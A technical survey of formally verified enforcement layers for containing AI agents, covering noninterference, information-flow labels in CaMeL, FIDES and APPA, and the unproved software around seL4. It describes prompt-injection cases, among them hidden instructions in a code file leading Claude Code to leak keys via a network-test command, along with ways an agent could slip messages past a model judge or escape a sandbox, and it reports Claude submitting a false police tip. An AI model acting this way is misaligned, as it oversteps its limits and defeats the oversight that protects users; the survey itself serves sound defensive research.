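Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined noninterference for a deterministic machine with several users. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Let *w* be any sequence of commands, and let *purge(w)* be the same sequence without the first group's commands. Noninterference requires that

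*out(w, u) = out(purge(w), u)*

for every *w* and every user *u* in the second group, where *out* is what *u* sees at the end. If the first group creates a file, for example, the system must go on telling *u* that no such file exists.

An agent usually receives secrets as data, so the corresponding requirement is that changing the secret changes nothing an unauthorised observer can see. Suppose an agent reads a confidential report on whether a merger will go ahead. It then emails Bob, who may not know the answer, to propose a time for a meeting. Here are three possible agents:

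| Agent | Time proposed if the merger is on | Time proposed if the merger is off |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ten | Ten |
| Second | Eleven | Eleven |
| Third | Ten | Eleven |

Only the third agent leaks the secret, and only to someone who knows how it chooses its proposal. It proposes ten when it reads "on", as the first agent would, and eleven when it reads "off", as the second agent would. A monitor that allows both harmless agents to work must therefore allow everything the third agent does. The leak is the difference between the third agent's two possible runs, and the monitor observes only one of them.

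*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a general theory of such requirements. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and each member is the complete set of runs of one permitted system. In the example, the hyperproperty contains the first and second agents' sets of runs but not the third's. A limit on the average response time over all runs is also a hyperproperty, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

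Some hyperproperties resemble safety properties, except that a finite set of finite runs shows the violation. For the third agent, two runs are enough. Clarkson and Schneider proved that if *k* runs are always enough, the hyperproperty can be verified by proving an ordinary safety property of *k* copies of the system running side by side. This requires code that people can reason about, so it doesn't work for an opaque agent.

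A monitor could instead remember earlier runs. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) explains that it would have to store them and keep checking the growing set, and according to *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018), the growing use of memory and time is unavoidable for some hyperproperties. Even a monitor that remembered every run might not prevent a leak. Suppose it remembers that the third agent proposed ten when the merger was on, and now refuses to let it propose eleven. Bob receives no email, and if he knows how the system works, he can infer that the merger is off. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (2022) likewise points out that shutting a system down to prevent a leak can itself reveal information.

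Language models usually generate text partly at random, which adds a further difficulty. Many versions of noninterference for systems with unpredictable behaviour require that certain other runs be possible. Clarkson and Schneider show that no finite set of observed runs can refute such a requirement, because the missing runs might still occur.

They also show that refinement, which carries ordinary properties from a specification to the code, does not always preserve secrecy. Suppose a specification allows a program to output 0, 1 or a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so the specification keeps it secret in this sense. A program that always outputs the secret bit refines the specification, since each of its outputs is allowed, but it reveals the secret every time. Refinement does preserve the hyperproperties that resemble safety, as well as the variant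 of noninterference that Murray and colleagues proved for seL4.

### The price of enforcing secrecy anyway

Schneider observes that monitors meant to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter policy that implies there is none. "No email to Bob after reading the report" is such a policy. It is a safety property that stops the third agent from using its emails as a signal, but it also stops the two harmless agents. Labels such as those in Agenra have a similar drawback, because the layer blocks a text labeled Confidential even if its contents would reveal nothing.

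Enforcing noninterference on AI agents blocks a lot of useful work. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) explain in *GIF* that any text a language model reads may influence anything it writes afterwards, so a cautious system must label nearly everything the model writes after reading a secret as secret too. They consider noninterference too strong a goal for such agents and propose measuring the influence instead. Their method slightly changes the numerical representation of a passage in the model's input and estimates how much the output shifts.

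In one example, a job applicant's CV contains an instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys. The method attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to this instruction and 27 bits to the employer's instructions. A machine-checked proof shows that, under certain assumptions, the measure is an upper bound on the true influence. However, the proof only covers small changes around one prompt. If the secret is whether a merger is on, replacing "the merger is on" with "the merger is off" may be a much larger change, so a low score would not prove that the secret is safe.

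Secrecy is easier to guarantee if the layer also controls what the agent reads. Hamlen and colleagues consider a policy under which a program must behave as if a secret file did not exist. No monitor can enforce this by watching the program, because it would have to compare the program's behaviour with and without the file. Rewriting the program so that its directory listings omit the file does enforce the policy, because the program then has nothing to react to. An enforcement layer can do the same by removing the file from a tool's output before the agent reads it.

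*Efficient Monitoring of Hyperproperties using Prefix Trees* (2021) mentions secure multi-execution, which takes this further by running a program several times at different security levels. The copy that writes to outsiders never receives the secret, so its messages cannot depend on it. This works even for an opaque agent. The technique requires extra computation, and the copy that writes to outsiders cannot use the secret even for an approved purpose. Sending Alice the public fields of the private report would still require an explicit release, such as the one Sanitize performs.

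### Actions and content

Moon and Varshney call a property "boundary-enforceable" if it is a condition on typed actions, their arguments, the modelled events and the system's state. An action is typed if it belongs to a fixed list of operations whose inputs have fixed formats. For an email, an enforcement layer can check the recipient, the size, the source of the text and the number of earlier messages; for a payment, it can check the amount and the account. These checks cover many of the most serious harms, such as paying the wrong account or copying a model's weights to an unapproved address.

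The layer cannot always check whether a message is true. Suppose an agent writes "The supplier has shipped the parts", and the layer has no record of shipments. The action, its arguments and the layer's state can be exactly the same whether the sentence is true or false, so no rule that depends only on those things can distinguish the two cases. Manipulation is similar, since it depends on what the reader believes and how the message affects them. The same problem arises in checking whether work is competent when its quality shows only later, or only to an expert.

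A layer can check text as well as actions against any criterion that people can state exactly and a program can decide. For instance, Schneider discusses proof-carrying code, where a program comes with a proof that it obeys a security policy and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. A layer could require such proofs for code that an agent writes. This would guarantee the property in the proof, but not that the code does what its users need.

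### A second model as the judge

A second model could judge whether each message is honest, and the layer could enforce the rule "send a message only if the judge approves it". This rule is a safety property, and people can prove that the layer obeys it even though the judge is another opaque model. The proof shows only that the judge approved every message sent. People would still have to test whether approved messages are honest, and the results may change when the agent does.

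Moon and Varshney rank guarantees by whether they cover tested inputs, a stated distribution of inputs, or every possible input. In their ranking, methods that rely on a model's learned behaviour reach the second level at best. Even that level is doubtful for a model judge, because the agent writes the messages being judged and can look for ones that the judge misreads. Štorek and colleagues evaluate model judges on benchmarks of attacks and leaks, with scores that combine the share of violations caught and the share of alarms that were correct. These scores are useful for choosing a judge, but they only measure its performance on those benchmarks.

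Suppose a judge misses 1% of manipulative messages, independently each time. An agent that can try 100 versions gets at least one past the judge with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the layer permits only three attempts, the probability is about 3%. The limit on attempts is a rule about actions, so people can prove that the layer enforces it. The 3% is not a proved bound, because a capable agent might get a message past the judge on the agent's first attempt.

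A judge is still worth adding if it can only refuse. Schneider shows that monitors working in tandem enforce all their safety policies together, so a poor judge cannot weaken the proved rules on recipients and amounts unless it can override a refusal. Extra refusals can still harm secrecy, because a judge that has read a secret may reveal something about it by what it refuses.

### Refusing everything

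A layer that refuses every request satisfies any safety policy that permits doing nothing, including the specification of the one-message layer. To exclude such a layer, the specification would have to require that the first request be allowed. Ligatti and colleagues' transparency condition generalises this requirement. It needs a separate proof, because a proof that a layer never allows too much does not show that it allows enough.

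Transparency ensures only that the layer does not interfere with runs the policy permits. If the policy forbids something the job requires, a transparent layer is as useless for that job as one that refuses everything. People therefore also need to show that at least one permitted run completes the job. Shivakumar and colleagues prove some results about usefulness for Agenra. Even if a permitted run would complete the job, an opaque agent might never choose it.

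## What an agent can bring about with the tools it is allowed to use

Even a layer that perfectly enforces its policy controls only which requests reach the tools. Premise 2 is that the permitted actions, alone or combined, have no forbidden effects. A proof about the layer can't establish this, because the effects also depend on the tools, other programs and the people who receive the results.

### Permission and authority

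*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) criticised earlier analyses of access control for considering only permissions and not authority, which includes indirect effects. If Bob has no permission to read a file but can query a program that can read it, he has the authority to learn whatever the program returns.

Authority can also shrink while permissions stay the same. Suppose Alice wants to lend Bob a file and later take it back. She gives him access to a small program that forwards his requests to the file until she switches it off. Bob still has permission to call the program after that, but it no longer forwards his requests. Earlier researchers claimed to have proved that systems built on capabilities, the unforgeable tokens that seL4 uses, cannot take access back. Miller and Shapiro reply that this analysis left out the behaviour of programs like the forwarder.

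An enforcement layer also forwards requests. The agent has permission only to send requests to the layer, but its authority includes whatever the tools do in response to the requests the layer passes on. An agent's tools are usually separately written programs. Miller (2006) warns in *Robust Composition* that when people combine such programs so that they can cooperate, the programs may instead interfere with one another in unexpected ways.

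Miller's definitions were informal. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposed formal ones, which separate what a subject can do now from what it may eventually be able to do. They also distinguish topological limits from behavioural ones. A topological limit depends on which programs can reach which others, on the assumption that each program does the worst it can. A behavioural limit also takes the programs' code into account. Only topological limits make sense for an opaque agent, but people can read the code of its tools and use the tighter behavioural limits for those.

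### The confused deputy

In 1988, Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory, which held both the compiler's usage statistics and the billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing file. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it held permissions from one party, took instructions from another, and had no way to tell whose permission it was using.

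The remedy is to make the requester hand over the permission together with the name. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that can both copy a file. "cp" receives two file names and needs permission to open any file the user might name. "cat" can do the same job using two files the shell has already opened, so it needs access to nothing else.

An agent that reads email with its user's permissions can become a confused deputy, because any sender can try to trick it into misusing those permissions. A tool can become the agent's confused deputy in the same way. If the mail tool accepts the name of a file to attach and opens the file with its own permissions, the agent can send files it cannot read itself, and a layer that checks only the recipient will allow it. Agenra, the layer in the report example, mostly avoids this because the agent can refer only to the results of earlier permitted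 calls.

### Can a right spread?

If an agent's permissions can change, people need to know what those permissions might become. In 1976, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman took a table of rights like Anderson's and added commands that change it. Each command checks whether certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes subjects and objects. A typical command lets the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it. They asked whether any sequence of commands can put a particular right into a cell that did not contain it.

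They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every set of commands, whether a right can spread. A table that can grow without limit can represent the memory of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Rights represent the symbols in that memory, and commands carry out the machine's steps. The commands can be written so that the right spreads exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that could always decide whether a right can spread would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

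Restrictions on the commands make the question easier:

- **Each command makes only one change to the table.** An algorithm exists, but the problem is NP-complete, so every known algorithm can take exponentially long.
- **No command creates subjects or objects.** The table then has finitely many possible forms, and a program could in principle try them all. Five subjects, five objects and three rights already give 2⁷⁵ forms, or about 4 × 10²².
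- **Rights spread only by a few fixed rules for taking and granting them.** In this "take-grant" model, an algorithm can answer in time proportional to the size of the system.

Undecidability in general does not rule out a proof about a particular system, such as seL4's authority confinement theorem. Designers of enforcement layers also choose which commands to include. If the agent can't add tools, start other agents or grant rights, its permissions never change, so the undecidable question doesn't arise.

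Many agents now install new skills, write their own tools and start other agents. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) presents a system in which none of this expands the agent's rights over existing resources. The agent may gain new ways to make requests, but the system checks each request against rights that the agent cannot extend. This is a sensible way to return to the easy case, but it determines only the agent's permissions, and the agent's authority may still exceed them.

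### Permitted calls that break a rule together

Suppose the agent in the report example gets two more tools. Copy puts a document into the team's shared folder, and Publish puts everything in that folder on the company's website. The policy lets Copy handle Confidential documents because only the team can open the folder. It also allows Publish because the folder has only ever held finished brochures. If the agent copies the private report and then publishes the folder, the report ends up on the website even though both steps follow the policy.

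"Never publish a folder that contains a confidential document" is a safety property, so a layer that keeps the necessary records could enforce it, but only if someone has thought of the rule first. Twenty tools make 380 ordered pairs of different tools and 6,840 ordered triples, and whether a combination is dangerous also depends on the arguments passed to each tool.

Other combinations are harder to exclude. Suppose Sanitize may release the number of employees and their total salary, but never anyone's individual salary. In March the summary lists ten employees and a total of $700,000. In April, after one of them has left and nothing else has changed, it lists nine employees and $622,000. Alice receives both summaries from separate runs of the agent, and both satisfy every condition in the policy. By subtracting the totals, she learns that the person who left earned $78,000.

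Even a single tool call can combine actions that are dangerous together. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it outside the company in one operation. A monitor that checks only what the agent read before the call finds nothing confidential and allows it.

### Effects after delivery

Once Alice has the summary, she can forward it to anyone. Zhang states that Agent libOS does not prevent a trusted recipient from passing data on. A message can also be a request. If Alice can restart a server and will do so when a colleague asks, an agent that may write to her has some authority over the server. Programs also react to messages, such as when a comment on a ticket starts an automatic build.

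Information stored during one task can affect a later one. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. The agent takes exactly the right steps in the right order, and the money goes to the attacker.

Ordinary web access gives an agent a lot of this kind of authority. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including submitting a false tip to a police site. A policy that permits web access without further restrictions also permits submitting such a form, and the police then decide how to respond.

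### Why a command shell empties the guarantee

A command shell runs whatever program text the agent gives it. The enforcement layer treats every use of the shell as the same typed action, "run a command", with the text as its argument. To tell harmless commands from harmful ones, the layer would have to predict what an arbitrary program will do, which no program can do in general. It can still prove that it recorded each command correctly, but that proof guarantees almost nothing about the command's effects.

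A list of approved commands helps less than it seems to, because an approved program may do more than its name suggests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but not before running a command that tests network connections. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and use that command to send them to the attacker's server.

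With a short list of typed actions, people can state what each one does and write a rule for it. Each action must also have a clear effect. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that controls a web browser and must comment on issue 745 in a project's issue tracker. It should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else. Nobody can sensibly write this rule in terms of clicks and keystrokes, since the same click may post a comment on one page and delete a project on another. The paper describes a system that instead checks the messages the browser sends to the website, because these show what a click will do. The system needs information from the website's developers about what the messages mean.

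*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) treats the model as an adversary that can act only through typed calls, and requires every kind of action in a run to be on a declared list. Metere calculates that such a list limits what the model can leak. With ten kinds of action plus refusal, each call conveys at most log₂ 11 bits, or about 3.5. But this counts only the kind of action chosen. If one of the ten is sending an email, the body of the email can contain the entire report. The guarantee therefore holds only if the rules restrict the arguments as tightly as the actions.

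Some jobs, especially programming, need a shell. The operator can run it on an isolated machine that has copies of a few files and no network. Whatever the agent types, it then has no authority outside that machine. Here the isolation contains the agent, and the proof about the layer adds little.

### Labels that travel with the data

The main response to the problem of combinations is to track where data came from. The system attaches a label to every value, recording who may read it and whether its source is trustworthy. If a text draws on two documents, only people who may read both may read the text, and the text is no more trustworthy than the less trustworthy document.

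This stops the agent from publishing the shared folder. The copied report keeps its label, and Publish requires content that everyone may read, so the layer refuses. Nobody had to foresee the combination of Copy and Publish. The payroll example gets past the labels because both summaries are Public, and so is anything Alice derives from them.

CaMeL (2025), a system from Google DeepMind, uses labels and splits the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A "privileged" model receives the user's request but no outside data, and writes a plan as a short program. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When the plan needs something from an untrusted text, such as an address in an email, the interpreter uses a "quarantined" model, which has no tools, to extract it, and stores the result as a labelled value. Before each tool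 call, a policy written in Python checks the arguments and their labels and allows or refuses the call.

An instruction hidden in an email therefore can't add a step to the plan, though it can still change a value that the plan uses. The labels are meant to catch that, but CaMeL has no general theorem showing that they always do. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies gaps. Suppose a variable starts as "no", and the plan changes it to "yes" only if a secret condition holds. If the condition does not hold, the program never touches the variable, so the variable keeps its public label even though the unchanged "no" reveals that the condition is false. CaMeL also retries failed plans in a loop outside the part that tracks labels, so information about earlier refusals can go untracked.

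In tests, CaMeL is very secure but often fails to complete ordinary tasks. Most of these tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat environments, and with attacks planted in the data the agent reads. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Garby and colleagues reran the banking tasks with two recent models. CaMeL completed 67% of them with one model and 71% with the other when its policies were off, but 37.5% with either model when they were on.

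These completion rates depend partly on the set-up. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that CaMeL needs a description of what each tool returns, because it has to write the plan before seeing any output, and that AgentDojo's own tool descriptions leave this out. On the attack results, Garby and colleagues point out that 97 of the 144 banking attacks require tool calls that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. Planning before reading defeats those attacks without any labels, so only the other 47 test the labels.

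A plan that exists in advance can also be analysed, because it is a small program, even though the agent itself is opaque. Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL to check the whole plan before any tool runs. Their extension can reject a plan that disconnects a computer from the network without first getting approval. It can also check liveness properties, such as whether the plan eventually closes every ticket it opens. Monitors that only refuse requests cannot enforce liveness properties. The check covers the plan but not its execution, so a ticket may stay open if a tool fails.

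### FIDES

FIDES comes from Microsoft, and Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define its labels precisely. A label is a pair (*R*, *t*), where *R* is the set of permitted readers and *t* is "trusted" or "untrusted". Two labels combine as

*(R₁, t₁) ⊔ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, the less trusted of t₁ and t₂)*.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are allowed to read a trusted report, and Ben, Carla and Dev are allowed to read an untrusted email. A text based on both is untrusted, and only Ben and Carla are allowed to read it.

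FIDES has two basic rules. An action with serious consequences may go ahead only if the choice of tool and its arguments depend on trusted data alone. Information may leave only if every recipient is a permitted reader. These rules severely limit a simple agent, because everything it writes after reading one untrusted email counts as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores the email under a name and shows the planning model only that name, so the model can forward the email without reading it. If the task depends on the contents, a separate model without tools reads the email and answers a question. FIDES can restrict the answer to yes or no, so that the email influences the plan by at most one bit.

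Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. Under explicit secrecy, the results visible to outsiders do not depend on secret data for any fixed sequence of tool calls, but the choice of sequence may depend on that data. An agent that knows whether the merger is on could send Bob one public document if it is and a different one if it isn't, without violating explicit secrecy. Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive because it would more or less forbid any publicly visible action after the agent reads a secret.

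On the AgentDojo benchmark, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent with no checks. The benchmark counted three successes against FIDES with its policies on, but Costa and colleagues inspected and excluded them, leaving none. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 41% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the environment, while the ordinary agent completed 70% to 99%. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but an operator does not know in advance where the attacks will be. The absence of successful attacks therefore shows that the mechanism works when the labels are right, but is little evidence of how often they will be right.

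Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that handles bug reports. A malicious report tells it to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment. The agent is allowed to read the file and to post comments, so checking each action separately would miss the attack. FIDES blocks the comment because reading the file put private data in the agent's context. However, if a developer forgets to label a tool, the release treats that tool as trusted and public, which removes the protection without warning. Microsoft is asking users whether the default should be stricter.

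### APPA

APPA, Kravchenko and colleagues' system, combines labels by the same rule but aims to let the agent do work that strict labels block. Before each call, it computes and checks the label that the agent would have afterwards. The tool that reads a ledger and emails it therefore fails the check before it reads anything. After the call, APPA checks what the tool returned, in case it differs from the tool's description.

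The agent can start a temporary copy of itself to read untrusted content, such as a web page. The copy returns only a form with fixed fields, such as a ticket number and a severity level, and APPA then discards the copy's transcript. When APPA refuses a call, it lists what could make the call acceptable, such as completing an earlier step or getting approval. An approval covers one exact call and leaves the labels unchanged, so the agent can't use it for anything else.

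Kravchenko and colleagues prove that no call with an unmet release condition goes ahead without such an approval, even if an adversary controls everything the model writes. They say this guarantees authorised and recorded release and is weaker than noninterference. The guarantee also assumes that the tool descriptions are accurate.

The measured results for the three systems come from different tasks and models, so they do not rank the systems:

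| System and test | Measured by | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, all of AgentDojo | *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 30% |
| CaMeL, banking tasks, policies on | Garby and colleagues | None in completed runs | 37.5% |
| FIDES with GPT-4o, AgentDojo | Costa and colleagues | None after inspection | 41% to 59% |
| APPA, AgentThreatBench | Kravchenko and colleagues | 0 of 720 | 64% to 77% |
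| APPA, Bench-Corp | Kravchenko and colleagues | 0 of 600 | 87% to 91% |

APPA's results suggest that much of the lost usefulness can be recovered. With one of the models, completion on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 simulated office workflows, fell to 35% without the lists of remedies and to 56.5% without the temporary copies, and no attack succeeded in either case. Kravchenko and colleagues also tested FIDES on Bench-Corp, where it completed 36% to 46% of the tasks and let 26% to 35% of the attacks through. But the policies they wrote for FIDES left out several of the benchmark's rules, such as those on exact recipients and the order of steps, so these results reflect the policies more than FIDES itself.

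### Labels and an opaque planner

These systems mainly defend against outsiders who plant instructions in data, which is a narrower problem than containing an opaque agent. Costa and colleagues assume the language model is trusted. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL treats text that the planning model writes directly into the plan as trusted. An agent with harmful aims of its own could write an attacker's account number into the plan, and the number would pass a check on its origin.

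Rules about who may read a report are less affected by this, because they don't depend on who made the plan. Rules about trust can also still work if they name the source. In the report example, the recipient must be the address the designated lookup returned, so an address the agent made up fails. An operator who wants to contain an opaque agent should therefore treat the agent's own text as untrusted, which will block more work than the measured figures suggest.

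### Who approves the exceptions

Strict labels block useful work because such work often breaks the rule they enforce. SPA, the system by Girrens and Wang, completed 53% of AgentDojo's tasks without label checks and 29% with them, while successful attacks fell to zero. Most of the drop in completed tasks came from those in which an action has to depend on outside data, such as paying an invoice using an account number that somebody else supplied.

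Such tasks need exceptions to the label rules. Declassification, which Sanitize performs, releases secret information, or something computed from it, to people who could not otherwise read it. Endorsement treats untrusted data as trusted. Whoever grants an exception makes a judgement that cannot be checked using the labels.

Garby and colleagues measured how exceptions affect an agent's usefulness and security. They built an agent inside a small programming language for which they have a machine-checked proof of a form of noninterference. Letting the agent's planning model endorse data raised the share of banking tasks completed from 62.5% to 75% with one model and from 54% to 65% with another. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Forbidding all endorsement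 blocks this attack, but it also blocks the legitimate payment.

Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing data does not weaken the protection of secrets, which limits the damage a bad endorsement can do. The model chooses its endorsements before it sees any untrusted data, which is a good defence against planted instructions but not against the model itself. They acknowledge that nothing stops an over-permissive planner from endorsing freely, so an operator who regards the planner as opaque has to let someone else decide what to endorse.

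APPA lets a fixed rule, a person or a second model approve exceptions, and the operator limits in advance what each may approve. A fixed rule is predictable but can check only what it can compute. APPA's forms, for instance, guarantee an answer's format but not its accuracy, so a manipulated copy of the agent can report a severe problem as minor. A form with a ticket number below one million, four severity levels and eight components also allows 32 million possible answers, so each one can carry about 25 bits of a secret.

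People can judge meaning, but they tire of approving requests and can be manipulated into approving them, as Costa and colleagues note. Microsoft describes its own approval prompts as coarse because they show which call FIDES blocked and why, but not the full history of the labels.

Approving each call separately also brings back the problem that harmless results can reveal private information when combined. Someone asked to approve the April payroll summary sees a number of employees and a total, both harmless on their own. The salary is revealed only by comparing them with the March summary, which someone else may have approved.

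## Unproved software around the proved core

Premise 3 is that every effect of the agent passes through the enforcement layer and that the software around the layer behaves as the proof assumes. Both conditions concern software that the proof doesn't describe, so the proof can't establish them and people have to check that software by other means. Several research groups have searched for bugs in and around verified programs and recorded where they found them, which provides some evidence about how the surrounding software fails.

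### Complete mediation depends on the deployment

Suppose an operator installs the one-message layer on two machines. On the first, the agent's only tool is the mail program, and only the layer has the password for the mail server. On the second, the agent can also run Python code, and the machine has an ordinary internet connection. The verified layer is the same on both, but on the second machine the agent can bypass it and send any number of messages. A correct installation can also lose complete mediation later, for example if an administrator adds a tool that uses the network directly or saves the mail password in a folder the agent can read.

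Moon and Varshney call complete mediation "effect exclusivity". They list several things that can break it, including direct calls to Python functions, calls to code in other languages, files and network connections that the agent's process can open by default, and flaws in the operating system. They recommend combining the verified layer with a sandbox, which uses the operating system or a virtual machine to restrict what a running program can reach.

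This is good advice, but it affects what the whole system guarantees. In Moon and Varshney's ranking, a sandbox offers the weakest kind of guarantee, which covers only the cases people have tested. If the system relies on the sandbox to stop the agent from bypassing the layer, containment is only as certain as the sandbox. They cite the example of Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let programs gain extra privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade.

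The sandbox matters most when an agent can run arbitrary programs, because such an agent can escape through any hole in it. A model only produces text, so an agent whose tools can't run code has few ways around the enforcement layer unless the software that reads the text has a flaw.

Text can also have effects without a tool call. Metere says the only fact needed about the model is that the surrounding software can intercept every tool call before it reaches the host machine. But Metere also says the model can write plain messages to the user, which are not tool calls. A user who trusts such a message may carry out an action that the layer would have refused. Shivakumar and colleagues are more careful, since Agenra's guarantees assume that protected replies also pass through a point the policy covers.

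An intercepted call can also have effects that are not intercepted. In Metere's design, a permitted call may start a script that then acts on the system directly. The guarantee therefore depends on a separate analysis, which has to work out in advance everything the script might do.

### What agent layers leave unproved

A permitted email in Agenra passes through both proved and unproved code. The agent names the stored results to use as the body and the recipient. Python code translates these names into the identifiers that the verified core uses, and passes the request to the core in JSON, a text format for data. The core is written in Lean, a programming language and proof system. It looks up the stored values, checks them against the policy and uses up the permission. Python code then calls the mail tool.

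An error in the code before or after the core can defeat a correct decision. If the Python code confuses two identifiers on the way in, the core checks a different request from the one the agent made. If it confuses two values on the way out, the mail tool sends something the core never checked. One condition that Shivakumar and colleagues list is therefore that Python must call exactly the operation Lean approved, with exactly the arguments it approved.

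The two verified agent layers leave similar things unproved:

| Part of the system | Moon and Varshney's layer for PocketFlow | Agenra |
|---|---|---|
| Reading requests | The parser for the model's output and the code that turns it into typed actions | Decoding requests and translating names into identifiers |
| Language tools | The Dafny verifier and compiler, and the Python runtime | The Lean compiler and runtime, and the Python code |
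| Connection to the tools | The match between modelled events and real effects | The JSON transport and the code that calls the tools |
| The tools themselves | No effects outside the modelled interface | Only declared effects, and no undeclared inputs |
| Underlying system | Sandbox, operating system and hardware | Protection of the layer against modification |

Operators are especially likely to get a tool's declared effects wrong, because they often connect tools that someone else wrote. Shivakumar and colleagues tested this mistake by declaring only some of the effects of a tool that performs several operations in one batch. The monitor allowed an undeclared deletion. The verified core could not detect the error, because it checks only the declarations and not what the tool does.

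Agenra also has to keep the agent from changing the policy or issuing its own approvals. Its checks for this run inside a single Python process, and Shivakumar and colleagues point out that they do not isolate arbitrary Python code. A tool that runs code in that process could therefore interfere with the layer. Operators should run such a tool in a separate process or on a separate machine.

Agenra's formal results assume that the layer handles one call at a time. Otherwise, two requests to email Alice could arrive together, and the layer could approve both before marking the permission as used. A lock prevents this within one instance of the layer. But if an operator ran two instances for the same task, each would presumably keep its own count, and Alice could receive two emails.

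Finally, in some integrations, the agent framework checks with Agenra before calling a tool. If the framework calls the tool despite a refusal, the check has no effect.

### What seL4 assumes about software, devices and set-up

Running the agent and the layer as separate programs on seL4 would solve some of these problems, since the kernel can keep the agent out of the layer's memory. The guarantee would then also depend on the assumptions behind the kernel's proofs, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists.

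Some of the kernel's own code is unproved. About 340 lines of the ARM version are in assembly language, which corresponds closely to the processor's own instructions. These lines run when a program enters or leaves the kernel and when the kernel operates the hardware directly. The proofs assume that these lines are correct. The proofs also leave out about 1,200 lines of boot code, because they start with the kernel already in memory and in a consistent initial state. The developers have reviewed this code by hand, and they once proved an earlier version of the boot code correct against a detailed specification.

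The developers proved that the kernel correctly uses virtual memory, which gives each program its own view of memory, to separate programs from one another. But virtual memory also affects how the kernel reads its own memory. The proof assumes that this memory behaves normally, and the developers justify the assumption by proving a set of conditions. They identified these conditions themselves, and the proof checker can't detect whether any are missing.

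The seL4 proofs also assume that devices using direct memory access (DMA) are absent or behave properly. Many network cards and disk controllers use DMA to read and write memory without going through the processor. Such a device could overwrite the kernel if its driver, the program that controls it, gave it the wrong address. The seL4 developers say that these drivers must be verified for the proof to carry over. A server that runs an agent will almost certainly have at least one DMA device, so its driver belongs to the trusted base. On some processors, even a driver that doesn't use DMA may halt the whole system by writing to a read-only device register.

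The guarantee also depends on how the operator builds and configures the system. On processors where the proofs extend to machine code, nobody has to trust the compiler, but only if the operator builds the kernel with the right settings. The integrity theorem also applies only if the rights that programs hold at the start fit the policy graph. If a start-up script gives the agent a capability to write to the layer's memory, the kernel will correctly let the agent use it. Of the configurations on seL4's status page, the Sabre Lite one has a proof about this initial set-up. On other machines, people have to check it some other way.

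seL4's developers say that assumptions are "not limitations or problems", because a complete list reduces the work of trusting a system from many thousands of lines to a few small pieces. They are right that this makes review much easier. But a piece can be small and still be where the errors are, as studies of other verified software have found.

### What seL4's manual promises programs

Even if all of these assumptions hold, a program that runs on seL4 may rely on behaviour that nobody has proved. According to an older seL4 description of the proofs, users may expect things of the kernel that the proved properties do not cover. In 2026, Sison described a specific gap of this kind in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*.

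The seL4 reference manual describes in English what each system call, or request to the kernel, does. To prove a program correct, programmers need each description as a Hoare triple, a formal statement that if certain conditions hold before the call, certain others hold when it returns. The seL4 proofs show that the kernel's C code follows an abstract specification, but nobody has finished proving that the specification satisfies the Hoare triples the manual implies.

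Sison's main example is the call seL4_Recv, which waits for a signal from another program. An enforcement layer could use it to wait for the agent's next request. The layer's programmer would expect, for example, that if the layer has used up its one message before the call, then when the call returns, a request has arrived and the layer's record still shows the message as used up.

This is hard to prove because the kernel may run many times before the call returns. The layer calls seL4_Recv, and if no signal is ready, the kernel suspends the layer. Other programs may then make system calls, and devices may interrupt the processor, any number of times before another program calls seL4_Signal and the kernel wakes the layer. The existing specification describes what the kernel does each time it runs, but the programmer needs a statement about the whole sequence.

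Such a proof can use an invariant, much like the proof for the one-message layer. The invariant would be that the layer is waiting and that everything that should stay the same has done so. Someone has to prove that the initial call establishes this, that every unrelated visit preserves it, and that the final signal has the result described in the manual. The integrity theorem is not enough because it limits what other programs can change in the layer, whereas seL4_Recv is the layer's own call, and the theorem does not guarantee that the kernel leaves the caller's other data unchanged.

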